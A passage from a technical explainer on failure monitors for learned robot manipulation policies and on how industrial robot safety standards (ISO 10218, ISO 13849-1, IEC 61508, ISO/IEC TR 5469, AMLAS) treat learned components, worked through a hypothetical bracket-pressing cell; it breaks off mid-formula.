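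Sentinel's comparison of successive plans needs many action samples. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, ran the comparison with 256 samples per step and without Sentinel's vision-language model. Each step took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own monitor, FAIL-Detect. In nearly all of their simulated tests, Sentinel raised its alarm only after an average successful rollout would have finished, so a timer would do almost as well.

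FAIL-Detect's most reliable score comes from a network trained to turn embeddings from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. When an embedding is unfamiliar, the network's output tends to be too large to fit that distribution. Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing would give 50%. With the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. A user who had to choose one score in advance would probably get somewhat lower accuracy.

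Römer and colleagues compared several monitors on three simulated and two real tasks. Balanced accuracy was 78% for FIPER, 69% for FAIL-Detect's score and 68% for Sentinel's plan comparison. For the failures they caught, the alarms came after 30%, 35% and 42% of the maximum rollout length, respectively. FIPER normally raises an alarm only if both the image score and the action score exceed their thresholds. The next table shows how much its results depend on that rule and on the type of threshold.

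| Alarm if | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Separate quantile at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, varying | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score is high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The first row is FIPER's main result, but its threshold carries no guarantee. A separate quantile at each step limits false alarms at that step, but they add up over a whole rollout. The conformal thresholds reduce false alarms by more than half but miss 28% to 41% of failures.

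Even these thresholds exceeded their false-alarm limits, which averaged 5.5%. The test rollouts included changed scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used one set of rollouts both to train the image score and to set the threshold, and on the real tasks that set had only ten successful rollouts. They chose each monitor's settings by its results on these five tasks, which probably makes all the monitors look better than they are.

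SAFE addresses a harder problem, because a VLA may receive instructions for which nobody has recorded any rollouts. It measures the probability that a failed rollout scores higher than a successful one, which is 50% for guessing. On simulated tasks left out of the monitor's training, the better version of SAFE averaged 78%. On a real robot, no monitor exceeded 64% on the three of 13 tasks left out of training. On three of the five benchmarks, SAFE also raised more false alarms on unseen tasks than the conformal limit allowed.

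Simulated rollouts on LIBERO end as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed ones last longest, and a score based only on elapsed time would separate the two perfectly. To remove this cue, the researchers compared scores after the same number of steps. Römer and colleagues found a similar effect in scores that accumulate over a rollout, which seemed to detect failures mainly by their length.

### A raised camera, a green towel and changed lighting

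Few tests of monitors isolate a change in appearance. FIPER's changed scenes had blocks of other sizes, shifted targets or a differently laid rope, so the robot usually had to move differently as well. Xu and colleagues tested a change in appearance in simulation by raising the outside camera by 10 centimetres during the rollout. One policy's success rate fell from 77% to 53% when hanging up a tool, and from 98% to 84% when moving a can. Monitoring thresholds set on the unaltered scenes still worked well.

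A real two-armed robot had to set a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill with a towel. The demonstrations contained only white and grey towels, and a diffusion policy's success rate fell from 82% to 52% when the towel was green. Alarm thresholds set in familiar scenes worked much less well here and in a towel-folding task with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula. With some scores, the monitor flagged most rollouts, including nearly all the successful ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the alarms on successful rollouts were justified, because the robot was slow or jerky.

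Recalibrating on successful rollouts from the changed scene helped. For the bracket cell, this means recording successful rollouts under the new lamps before relying on the monitor. Xu and colleagues also observed that their learned scores sometimes responded more to simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than to the images. Such a monitor could miss a visual change entirely.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE for such changes. They altered scenes and instructions, reran the unchanged policy and added the new rollouts to the monitor's training data, its calibration data or both. On a real robot, the alterations included a soft toy beside the target and a black or white background. The test rollouts contained stronger changes, including new objects, clutter and different lighting. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share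 of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect monitor scores 1.

| Monitor | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every rollout | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, altered scenes in calibration | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFE, altered scenes in training | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.54 | 0.81 |

The altered scenes helped, mostly through training. For π0, however, every version had a lower F1 score than a rule that raises an alarm in every rollout. Such a rule would be useless in a factory, but it gets a high F1 score when failures are common, and its score here implies that about 58% of π0's test rollouts failed. The scores are also averages over false-alarm limits from 10% to 90%, most of which no factory would accept. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that their method doesn't restore the conformal guarantee, and that unanticipated changes may still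 degrade it.

### Unfamiliar images and failing policies

If somebody paints the wall behind the press green, every image in the bracket cell becomes unfamiliar, but the policy may seat brackets as well as before. In the comparison by Römer and colleagues, a monitor that measured only the distance to clusters of familiar embeddings flagged 76% of successful rollouts. FIPER requires both scores to be high, which is meant to prevent such false alarms because a harmless new wall should leave the actions consistent.

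The same rule can miss a policy that is consistently wrong. For example, after the camera above the tray has tilted, the action samples may all agree on the same wrong place, so the action score stays low and FIPER raises no alarm. Both kinds of score also miss some failures that involve no such shift. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which also combines a feature score with an action score, shows real rollouts in which both scores looked normal for so long that the alarm came late or never.

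For lighting, a more direct question is how much the light changes the policy's actions. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TipDex-VTLA*, edited the lighting in recorded images and ran the same policy on the original and the edited version, with the same random numbers. From the two predicted movements, $a$ and $a'$, they calculated a reliability value

$$q=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(a,a')}{\lambda}\right)$$

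where MSE is the mean squared difference and $\lambda$ sets the scale. The value is 1 if the light makes no difference and approaches 0 as the movements diverge. A small network then learned to estimate $q$ from a single image, so the robot needs no comparison image during operation. A dim picture in which the bracket's outline stays clear could get a high value, and one with a reflection across the grasping point a low one.

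When $q$ is low, the robot hand in this study keeps moving and relies more on touch sensors to correct its movement. Average success on four real tasks was 87.5% in normal light and 73.8% in unseen light, so the correction did not remove the whole effect of the unseen light. Ge and colleagues stress that $q$ is not a probability of success. A policy that reaches for the wrong place under both kinds of light gets a $q$ of 1.

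### What happens after an alarm

The robot can stop, retry, call a person or fall back on a simpler routine, such as moving the arm clear of the press. Tests in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* suggested that a short pause suits a temporary disturbance, but a retry under permanent new lamps may fail the same way the first attempt did. None of these responses replaces a safety-rated stop, and a monitor that people rely on for protection has to meet separate requirements.

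*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier systems mostly responded with simple retries, and instead uses FAIL-Detect's score to steer the policy. A second network learns which actions tend to lead to success and to familiar states, and nudges each movement towards these actions. In simulated tasks with a robot hand, the success rate was 96% normally and 80% when the researchers disturbed the physics, both about 20 points above the best alternative. They did not change how the scene looked. Steering towards familiar states would probably help less under new lamps, because no movement of the arm makes the images familiar again.

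Calling a person is the most dependable response, but it can take up a lot of that person's time. At half a minute per rollout, the bracket cell makes 960 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If the policy fails in 1% of them and the monitor catches nine failures in ten, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 48 false alarms and nine correct ones. If each alarm takes two minutes to check, the worker spends almost two hours of the shift on them. At FIPER's 35% false-alarm rate, there would be more than 330 false alarms. Limiting false alarms to one per shift requires at least 959 successful rollouts for calibration, and the monitor would miss more failures at the higher threshold.

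Wan and colleagues describe the same conflict for robots that ask for help, which must ask early enough to prevent a failure but rarely enough not to overburden the operator. One of the systems they survey, ThriftyDAgger, gives the robot a fixed budget of human interventions. The owner should set that budget before the acceptance test and count every rescued rollout separately, so that the policy doesn't get credit for brackets that the worker seated.

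Repeated alarms are stronger evidence of a change than a single alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 5% and alarms are independent, five or more alarms in ten successful rollouts would occur by chance only about once in 16,000 sets of ten. Such a result after the lamps change is good evidence that the scene or the policy's behaviour no longer matches the calibration data. It doesn't show whether the policy still works, so the owner has to stop production and run new trials under the new lamps.

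## How do industrial robot standards protect people without trusting the policy?

While the owner of the bracket cell runs new trials under the new lamps, a worker still has to refill the tray, and nobody knows yet how the policy will move the arm. Industrial robot standards protect the worker by setting limits around the arm that apply whatever the policy commands. The main standard is the two-part ISO 10218. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025), the 2025 edition took nearly eight years and is the first major revision since 2011.

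### One part for the arm, another for the cell

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) is mainly for robot manufacturers. It treats the robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm isn't a finished machine until it has a gripper, a workpiece and a job. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the robot application, meaning the arm with its gripper, workpieces, task program and supporting machinery. In the bracket cell, that includes the cameras, the tray, the brackets and the press.

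Part 2 is mainly for integrators, the companies that assemble such cells. An owner who buys an arm and builds the cell in-house has to meet the same requirements, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* points out. Both parts apply only to workplaces that the public cannot normally enter and where everyone is a working adult, so they would not cover the same arm and policy in a shop or a home.

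Both parts start from a risk assessment under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. Part 2 adds a list of tasks that the integrator must consider. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions chapter by chapter in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* and found that this list had grown from 10 tasks to 22. The new tasks include integrating software and changing the application. Replacing the policy plausibly counts as either, so after retraining, the owner should review the risk assessment and repeat the acceptance test.

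Many of the protective measures are safety functions, whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. ISO 10218 specifies how reliable they must be using performance levels (PL) from ISO 13849-1, which run from a to e, with e the strictest, or safety integrity levels (SIL) from IEC 62061, which run from 1 to 3. The 2011 edition of Part 1 required PL d or SIL 2 for all robots. The new edition accepts PL b or SIL 1 for Class I robots, whose manipulator weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at most 250 millimetres per second. All other robots are Class II and still need PL d or SIL 2. A binding annex of Part 2 now sets a minimum level for each safety function of the cell as a whole.

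### Is there a rule for machine learning?

ISO lists seven main changes in Part 1, including cybersecurity, the robot classes and collaborative applications, and four in Part 2. Machine learning does not appear in either list, in the headings of either table of contents, or in the comparison by Hartmann and colleagues. The 2025 edition therefore almost certainly has no section on learned policies. A requirement clause might still mention them, but ISO leaves those clauses out of its free previews and sells the full text.

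The standard still covers a cell with a learned policy. ISO counts the task program as part of the application and lists vision systems as an example of a robot system's equipment. Since the policy serves as the task program, the integrator has to assess it with the rest of the application, apparently without any special rules for learned policies.

Part 2's section on lighting refers to two workplace lighting standards. Those standards are about light for people, so the new lamps could presumably meet them and still make the policy fail.

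### Limits that the policy cannot change

Safety functions, which are separate from the policy, measure what the arm is actually doing and stop it when it reaches a limit. They don't need camera images or any information about the policy. The table shows how this could work in the bracket cell.

| Command from the policy | Safety function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move at 2 m/s | Speed monitoring, set to 1 m/s | The arm stops when it exceeds the limit |
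| Reach over the worker's bench | Software-based limit on the arm's space | The arm stops at the boundary |
| Approach the tray while the worker is there | Separation monitoring | The arm stops before the worker can reach it |
| Press hard against an obstacle | Force limiting | The force stays below the set value |
| Start moving while the arm has to stand still | Monitored standstill | The arm stops and loses power |

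In each safety function, a sensor detects the person or the excessive speed, a safety controller evaluates the signal, and a switch or brake stops the robot. The policy is not involved in any of these steps, so it cannot change the limits, though it can make the cell unproductive by repeatedly hitting them.

That holds only if nobody can change the settings by accident. The 2025 edition requires protection against unauthorised changes, an assessment of cyber threats, and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the settings that shows whether any of them has changed. In the bracket cell, the computer that downloads new versions of the policy should have no write access to the safety controller. After a stop, a restart interlock can keep the arm still until a person resets it, whatever movement the policy commands next.

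Runtime monitors can stop the arm too, but the safety argument has to work without them. For example, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, describes a robot with a laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles. The paper leaves this sensor out of its safety calculation because nobody had established the sensor's performance level or its independence from the rest of the robot.

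### A distance of 1.09 metres

Separation monitoring stops the arm when a person comes too close. The required distance has to cover how far the person and the arm can move before the arm comes to rest. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, contained a formula for this distance, and the 2025 edition moved the calculation into a binding annex of Part 2. For constant speeds, the formula is

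$$S=v_h\,(t_r+t_s)+v_r\,t_r+d_b+C$$

where $v_h$ is the speed of the person, $v_r$ the speed of the arm, $t_r$ the reaction time before braking starts, $t_s$ the stopping time and $d_b$ the braking distance. The allowance $C$ covers measurement errors and the distance a hand can reach past the point of detection.

Suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm, moving at 1.0 m/s, needs another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. With allowances of 0.20 metres, the distance is

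$$S=1.6\times 0.4+1.0\times 0.1+0.15+0.20=1.09\ \text{m}$$

None of these terms depends on the policy. Speed monitoring enforces the 1.0 m/s limit whatever speed the policy commands, and the braking distance is a property of the arm at that speed. Manufacturers measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. Part 1 does not require these measurements for robots with safety functions that limit stopping time or distance. Even if glare from the new lamps makes the policy drive the gripper straight at the worker, a distance of 1.09 metres is still enough.

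The calculation depends on the other assumptions. A worker who runs or stumbles towards the arm can exceed 1.6 m/s, and the owner should check that the new lamps don't disturb an optical sensor. The distance $S$ also depends heavily on the arm's speed limit. With the same deceleration, raising the limit to 2.0 m/s would double the stopping time and quadruple the braking distance, which would increase $S$ to 2.12 metres. At 0.25 m/s, 0.51 metres would be enough, but the arm would take much longer with each bracket.

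The owner could instead install a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the arm when something interrupts them. Ding and colleagues give the formula from ISO 13855, the standard for placing such devices:

$$S=K\,T+C,\qquad C=8\,(d-14)$$

Here $S$ and $C$ are in millimetres, $T$ is the total stopping time in seconds, and $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. $K$ is 1,600 mm/s for a walking person and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm. With $T=0.4$ and $d=30$, the curtain must be 0.77 metres from the hazard for a walking person and 0.93 metres for a reaching arm. The owner doesn't need to account for the robot's own movement if they measure from the edge of the space that the arm cannot leave.

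### When the arm may touch a person

Keeping this distance is impractical if the worker refills the tray while the arm is moving. ISO/TS 15066 also described power and force limiting, a method that allows people and robots to touch but keeps every contact below biomechanical limits. The specification contained limits for 29 regions of the body, based on pain thresholds. The limits differ between quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps a hand against the tray, and transient contact, in which the hand can recoil.

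Most of this content is now in Part 2. The limits are still in an informative annex, which is not binding by itself, but the main text refers to it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, integrators must now measure the forces and pressures of possible contacts, which requires special equipment.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" because, ISO explains, only an application can be verified and validated as collaborative. For example, an arm that pushes with a force of 100 newtons through one square centimetre of a rounded gripper produces a pressure of 1 N/mm². If the same arm pushes with the same force through a bracket edge that touches only 5 mm² of skin, the pressure is 20 N/mm², which could cut the worker's hand. Part 2 therefore covers measures such as rounded edges, larger contact surfaces and soft coverings.

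A learned policy makes the measurements harder to plan. According to Hartmann and colleagues, integrators choose the critical measurement points by experience. With a programmed path, they can look for places along that path where the arm might trap a hand. A policy has no fixed path, so the integrator has to consider every place the arm can reach within its limits. Restricting the arm to the space between tray and press would make this much easier. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that integrators could use simulations to find the critical points. The simulator would have to model the arm's forces correctly, but it wouldn't have to reproduce the glare on the steel.

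The distinction between a robot and its application also matters when a manufacturer advertises a certificate. In 2026, the company behind the Mantis MR-1 announced a certification for the robot. A certificate under Part 1 can show that a robot's own safety functions reach the required level. It cannot cover the brackets, the press or the place where the worker stands, and it does not show that a policy on the robot completes its task. Before relying on such an announcement, a buyer should find out who issued the certificate, which edition of the standard it applies to and which safety functions it covers.

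### One dangerous failure in a million hours

ISO 13849-1 expresses the reliability of a safety function as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it would keep the function from working when somebody needs it. PL d covers probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, or one dangerous failure in one to ten million hours.

Engineers calculate this figure from data about the components. Suppose the arm's power runs through a contactor, a heavy switch whose contacts can weld together so that it no longer opens. Suppose also that 10% of contactors of this type have failed dangerously after a million switching operations. At ten operations per hour, the average time to a dangerous failure is about

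$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.1\times 10}=1{,}000{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

so a single contactor would just reach the upper limit of PL d, with nothing to spare for the sensor and the controller. A second contactor in series helps a great deal, because the power stays on only if both fail. The safety controller also has to check both, so that it discovers the first failure before the second occurs. The calculation further allows for a shared cause, such as overheating, that could disable both at once.

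Ding and colleagues cite a worked example from Siemens for an emergency stop with two monitored contactors:

| Step | Parts | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its inputs and outputs | 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ |

The total corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 136 million hours and reaches PL e.

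Nobody could show such a rate by watching the cell. By the zero-failure reasoning that gave 59 faultless brackets, supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour with 95% confidence takes

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{10^{-6}}\approx 3.0\ \text{million hours}$$

without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one cell, or about four months for a thousand identical cells running day and night. Even these hours would count only if somebody regularly tested the function, because a dead light curtain looks like a working one until a person walks through it.

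A policy that makes 120 attempts per hour and fails in 1% of them fails 1.2 times per hour, about a million times the upper limit for PL d. This comparison shows only the difference in scale, because most of the policy's failures are harmless, such as a missed bracket, while the limit applies only to failures that leave people without protection.

The two numbers also describe different kinds of failure. The limit for PL d concerns random hardware failures, such as a welded contact, which occur at a fairly predictable rate across many identical parts. A policy's errors are systematic, because they follow from what it learned and the scene its cameras capture. New lamps could make a policy fail in a hundred cells at once, even if the hardware is intact. A second copy of the policy would offer little protection, since it would tend to make the same mistakes. ISO 13849-1 deals with systematic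 faults, including those in ordinary software, mainly through requirements for development and testing. How these requirements apply to a learned component matters only if that component performs a safety function, and the policy in the bracket cell does not.

### Dropped parts, sharp edges and the press

Limits on speed, force and space don't remove every hazard. The policy can still drop a part by opening the gripper at the wrong moment, even if the gripper is designed to keep its hold when the power fails. A bracket released one metre above the floor while moving horizontally at 1.0 m/s lands about 45 centimetres further on and can then slide or bounce. ISO notes that the risk depends on the payload, and contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. For sharp steel brackets, the integrator might add a low screen around the arm, which protects people wherever the policy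 drops them.

The press is a bigger concern because it may throw out fragments of a crooked bracket. The switch in the fixture could block the press until the bracket sits correctly. But if people rely on the switch for protection, its circuit becomes a safety function and needs its own performance level. A closed guard that contains any fragments would protect people without relying on the switch or the policy. The press may also have to meet other standards, because ISO 10218 doesn't replace the standards for machines around the robot.

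Without a screen or guard, the risk assessment has to include the policy's success rate. At 960 attempts per shift, a policy that drops one bracket in a thousand drops about one per shift. If the new lamps raise the drop rate to one in ten, the worker has to deal with 96 per shift, and could step on sharp metal or reach into the cell each time. The owner would then need evidence about the policy under the new lamps for safety as well as commercial reasons.

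### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All of these arrangements assume that the robot can stop safely, which is reasonable for a fixed arm. Part 1 requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails, so cutting the power immediately (a category 0 stop) is a dependable last resort.

A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power mid-step. Ordinary machines become safe passively, without energy or computation, but a humanoid has to keep balancing. Ding and colleagues call this difference the fail-passive gap. Even an ordinary stop command is risky, because the robot can lose its balance if it halts too abruptly, and if one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first.

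They built a small cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid to find out how much of such a system existing standards can cover. The robot carries small cubes between two stations along a conveyor, in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A light curtain guards the open side. When someone interrupts it, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio, and the robot should come to a balanced standstill. The usual methods apply to the light curtain and the safety controller. The last step, stopping the robot, is performed by contactors in the Siemens example. Here it has no failure rate, because it depends on the manufacturer's balancing software and on an onboard computer without a safety rating.

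The stop is also slow. Coming to a standstill takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and Ding and colleagues estimate the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds, including a typical radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the radio link fails, the system waits up to 192 milliseconds before it triggers the stop, and the longest total response is then about 1.27 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers two metres in that time, which is more than the width of the cell, and the humanoid may also be walking towards them.

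In 12 tests, Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four ways, for instance by switching off the radio access point. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes in 12 tests support a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. That is encouraging for a prototype, but the researchers say they do not claim a performance level for the complete system.

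As of August 2026, there appeared to be no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. ISO has started work on one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. The standard is difficult to write partly because humanoids lack the separation between controller and safety functions that protects the worker in the bracket cell. A humanoid can stop safely only while its balancing software works, so its safety functions depend on its controller.

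## What do standards require when a learned component performs a safety function?

Suppose the owner of the bracket cell replaces the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that recognises people. The network can distinguish a worker from a passing trolley, so it stops the arm less often. But the arm now stops for the worker only if the network recognises the worker, which makes the network part of a safety function. The policy can also become part of a safety function. If the press has no guard and no switch checks the fixture, only the policy's accuracy protects the worker from fragments of a crooked bracket.

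### A wrong output as a systematic fault

The basic standard for electronic safety functions is IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 3 covers software. Software faults, like a policy's errors, are systematic because they recur whenever the same input is repeated.

Likewise, if a trained detector overlooks a worker in grey overalls in front of a grey press, the cause is its training, and replacing the computer would not help.

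Accuracy per image can hide such a fault. Suppose the detector processes 28 images per second and misses the worker in 1% of them. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing ten images in a row would be one in 10²⁰. But the network may miss a worker in grey overalls all the way from the door to the tray.

Testing alone can hardly show that a learned detector is reliable enough for PL d, just as nobody could confirm the PL d failure rate by watching the cell. If a worker approaches the moving arm ten times an hour and every missed approach is dangerous, PL d allows the detector to miss at most one approach in ten million. Showing this takes about 30 million approaches without a miss, which would take nine and a half years at one approach every ten seconds. The result would hold only for the lamps, clothes and people in the test.

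In the draft definitions for a new edition of IEC 61508, IEC (2025) concedes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A developer who meets all the standard's requirements may still claim the target failure rate. For ordinary software, these requirements include a written specification, a structured design and tests of each module. They are based on industry's experience that teams who work this way leave few dangerous flaws.

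That experience comes from hand-written code, where a reviewer can trace a rule such as "stop if the distance is below 1.09 metres" back to the requirement behind it. No single weight in a detector corresponds to a requirement, and nobody can define in pixels what a person looks like, just as nobody could define "the bracket in the tray". The same paperwork therefore supports a weaker conclusion for a network, and more of the evidence has to come from its data and tests.

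### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The current edition of Part 3, from 2010, does not forbid learned person detectors, but it also does not explain how to develop one. Its tables of software techniques list "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards, and SIL 2 is the usual counterpart of PL d. This entry applies to programs that use AI to correct faults in a running system, not to person detectors. Even in those programs, a developer can use the technique if they justify it and agree on it with the assessor.

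The third edition will not explain it either. The 2025 draft of Part 3 mentions AI only in its scope, where it refers readers to outside guidance, which implies that the old row is gone. The draft has an annex on "data driven systems", but the annex's headings are about configurable parameters, so it seems to cover programs that engineers adapt with tables of data.

The new edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI into three software technology classes. According to the draft scope of Part 1, published for comment by the British standards body BSI, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows safety integrity levels (SILs) for the hardware that runs such software. A buyer who sees "SIL 2" on a computer for AI should therefore check whether the rating covers the hardware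 or the neural network. The matching sentence in BSI's consultation text for Part 3 is garbled, so the treatment of classes II and III there is unclear.

Voting on the final text of Part 3 closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry for IEC (2026), and the standard had not been published by 15 November. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027.

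### Usage levels and technology classes

The three classes come from a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that AI controls, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions.

A technology belongs to class I if developers can apply the existing functional safety standards to it in full. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify further properties and methods that reduce the risk enough. In class III, nobody knows of properties and methods that would do so. The small networks that Corsi and colleagues verified, which take a few measured distances as input, might qualify for class I. A camera-based person detector could belong to class II if its developers can limit the range of people, viewpoints and lighting it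 has to handle. A VLA with billions of parameters is hard to place in any class but III.

Usage levels describe the role that the AI plays. The examples in the table apply them to the bracket cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety-related system and can make its decisions | Network that detects people and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works in the safety-related system without making its decisions | Network that reports a dirty camera lens |
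| B1, B2 | Serves only during development, with or without automated decisions | Program that labels training images |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The manipulation policy |
| D | Lies outside and cannot affect it, because of strict separation | Network that counts finished brackets |

The policy belongs to level C rather than D because it can wear out the parts that protect people. In the earlier calculation, a contactor that switched ten times per hour lasted an average of a million hours before a dangerous failure. If glare makes the policy exceed the speed limit 100 times per hour, and each stop opens the contactor, the average falls to 100,000 hours. The contactor's dangerous failure rate alone is then ten times the limit for PL d. A rule that shuts the cell down after a few such stops would prevent this.

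Without a guard on the press, the policy moves up to level A1, where a class III technology has no recognised route to approval. Adding the guard brings the policy back to level C and is much easier than finding new evidence about it.

New lamps can change a learned detector's class, though not its usage level. If the argument for class II relied on a known range of lighting, it no longer holds when the lighting is outside that range.

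TR 5469 contains no binding requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out, but developers may still have to follow it. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) predicts in its slides that certification bodies will "require" technical reports and specifications of this kind.

### The missing specification for class II

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the report into requirements. DIN, the German standards body, lists Part 1 as requirements on processes, methods, techniques and architectures, for use alongside functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will contain application examples. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI and includes details specific to machine learning.

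Work on Part 1 began in May 2024. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and no part appears to have been published by late 2026. The third edition of IEC 61508 may therefore come out before the document it depends on for class II. Until that document is published, a developer has to agree on the methods with the assessor case by case. New lamps would presumably count among the risk factors in the series, but the owner cannot rely on a draft for guidance on handling them.

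### Cameras that recognise an empty floor

Standards exist for camera-based protective devices, but the developers of those devices solved an easier problem. The IEC 61496 series covers equipment that detects people without contact, such as light curtains. It includes technical specifications for cameras that compare the scene with a known reference pattern and for stereo cameras that measure distance.

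A device of the first kind monitors a printed pattern, for example on the floor, and stops the machine when something covers it, so it doesn't need to recognise people. If new lamps wash out the pattern, the device detects the floor as covered and stops the machine. A learned person detector tends to fail in the opposite direction, because it gives the same output for a worker it cannot recognise as for an empty floor.

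The series also requires tests with interfering light. A learned detector would need these tests, but they would not be enough, because they don't vary the clothes, postures and backgrounds that can cause a network to make errors. The specification IEC TS 62998-1 may be a better starting point because it allows new types of sensor and covers how the surroundings affect detection, though it was not written specifically for neural networks.

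The owner could instead train the detector to recognise the empty floor, and have it stop the arm whenever it has low confidence that the floor is empty. This detector would tend to fail safely under new lamps, but it would also stop the arm for the trolley, so the owner would lose much of the reason for replacing the light curtain.

### A safety case for the detector

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for the part of this argument that concerns a trained component. They call it AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (2021). It has six stages, which could look like this for the person detector:

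1. The team describes the operating conditions, such as three listed lamp settings, 300 to 1,000 lux and at most two workers, and the detector's role in the safety function.
2. It turns that role into measurable requirements. For example, the detector must recognise a person before they come within 1.09 metres of the arm in at least 99.9% of approaches, whatever they wear and whichever listed lamps are on.
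3. It sets requirements for the data. The images must be relevant to this cell, cover all the stated conditions, carry correct labels and contain enough of the rare cases, such as a crouching worker in dim light.
4. It trains the network and records the choices it made along the way.
5. It tests the network on images that the developers did not use. Supporting the 99.9% with 95% confidence takes 2,995 approaches without a miss.
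6. It installs the detector in the cell, tests the whole system, and arranges for monitoring of the operating conditions and a record of errors.

At each stage, the team also writes down why the result supports the overall claim. An assessor can then see which claims each piece of evidence supports, and which claims fail if that evidence is wrong.

New lamps are not on the list from the first stage, so the safety case stops covering the cell once they are installed, even if the detector works perfectly under the new light. The owner has to go back to the light curtain, record approaches under the new lamps and test the detector on the recordings. If the detector passes, the team can add the lamps to the list without retraining. If it fails, the team returns to the data and training stages.

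A light sensor could enforce part of the list by stopping the cell when the illuminance leaves the stated range. The sensor would then need its own performance level, and it would not detect a change in the light's angle if the illuminance stayed the same.

AMLAS sets out what the team has to argue, but the team and the assessor must decide how much evidence is enough. A detector that recognises 99.9% of approaches could miss 10,000 times as many as the PL d example allows. A more realistic design would use the detector to slow the arm when somebody is still far away, and a light curtain near the arm to stop it. The detector would then improve productivity by reducing how often the arm stops, and anyone it missed would still interrupt the curtain.

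### Two computers and one blind spot

Engineers often protect a safety function against failures by building it twice. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to person detection. The prototype aims at PL d with Category 3, an ISO 13849-1 design in which no single fault may disable the safety function. Two identical low-cost computers each run a detection network, calculate the distance to people and can stop the robot. They also monitor each other's supply voltage and exchange regular signals.

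Over 10,000 processing cycles, the response took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average and never more than 58. When the researchers deliberately caused faults, the system detected a frozen AI processor after 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop after 38. It took two seconds to detect a sensor fault, because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. In that time, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 metres, protected only by the other computer. The other computer is also the only protection during a restart, which takes about 40 seconds.

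These tests concern timing and hardware. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the detector misses a person, although one of their three test scenes includes a partly hidden worker. They present the prototype as a path towards PL d and do not claim full certification.

The prototype also illustrates a systematic fault that a second computer cannot catch. During development, a language model helped to derive the safety distance from the standard, subject to checks by engineers. The result is

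$$d\ge v_{\max}\,T_{\text{stop}}+d_{\text{offset}}$$

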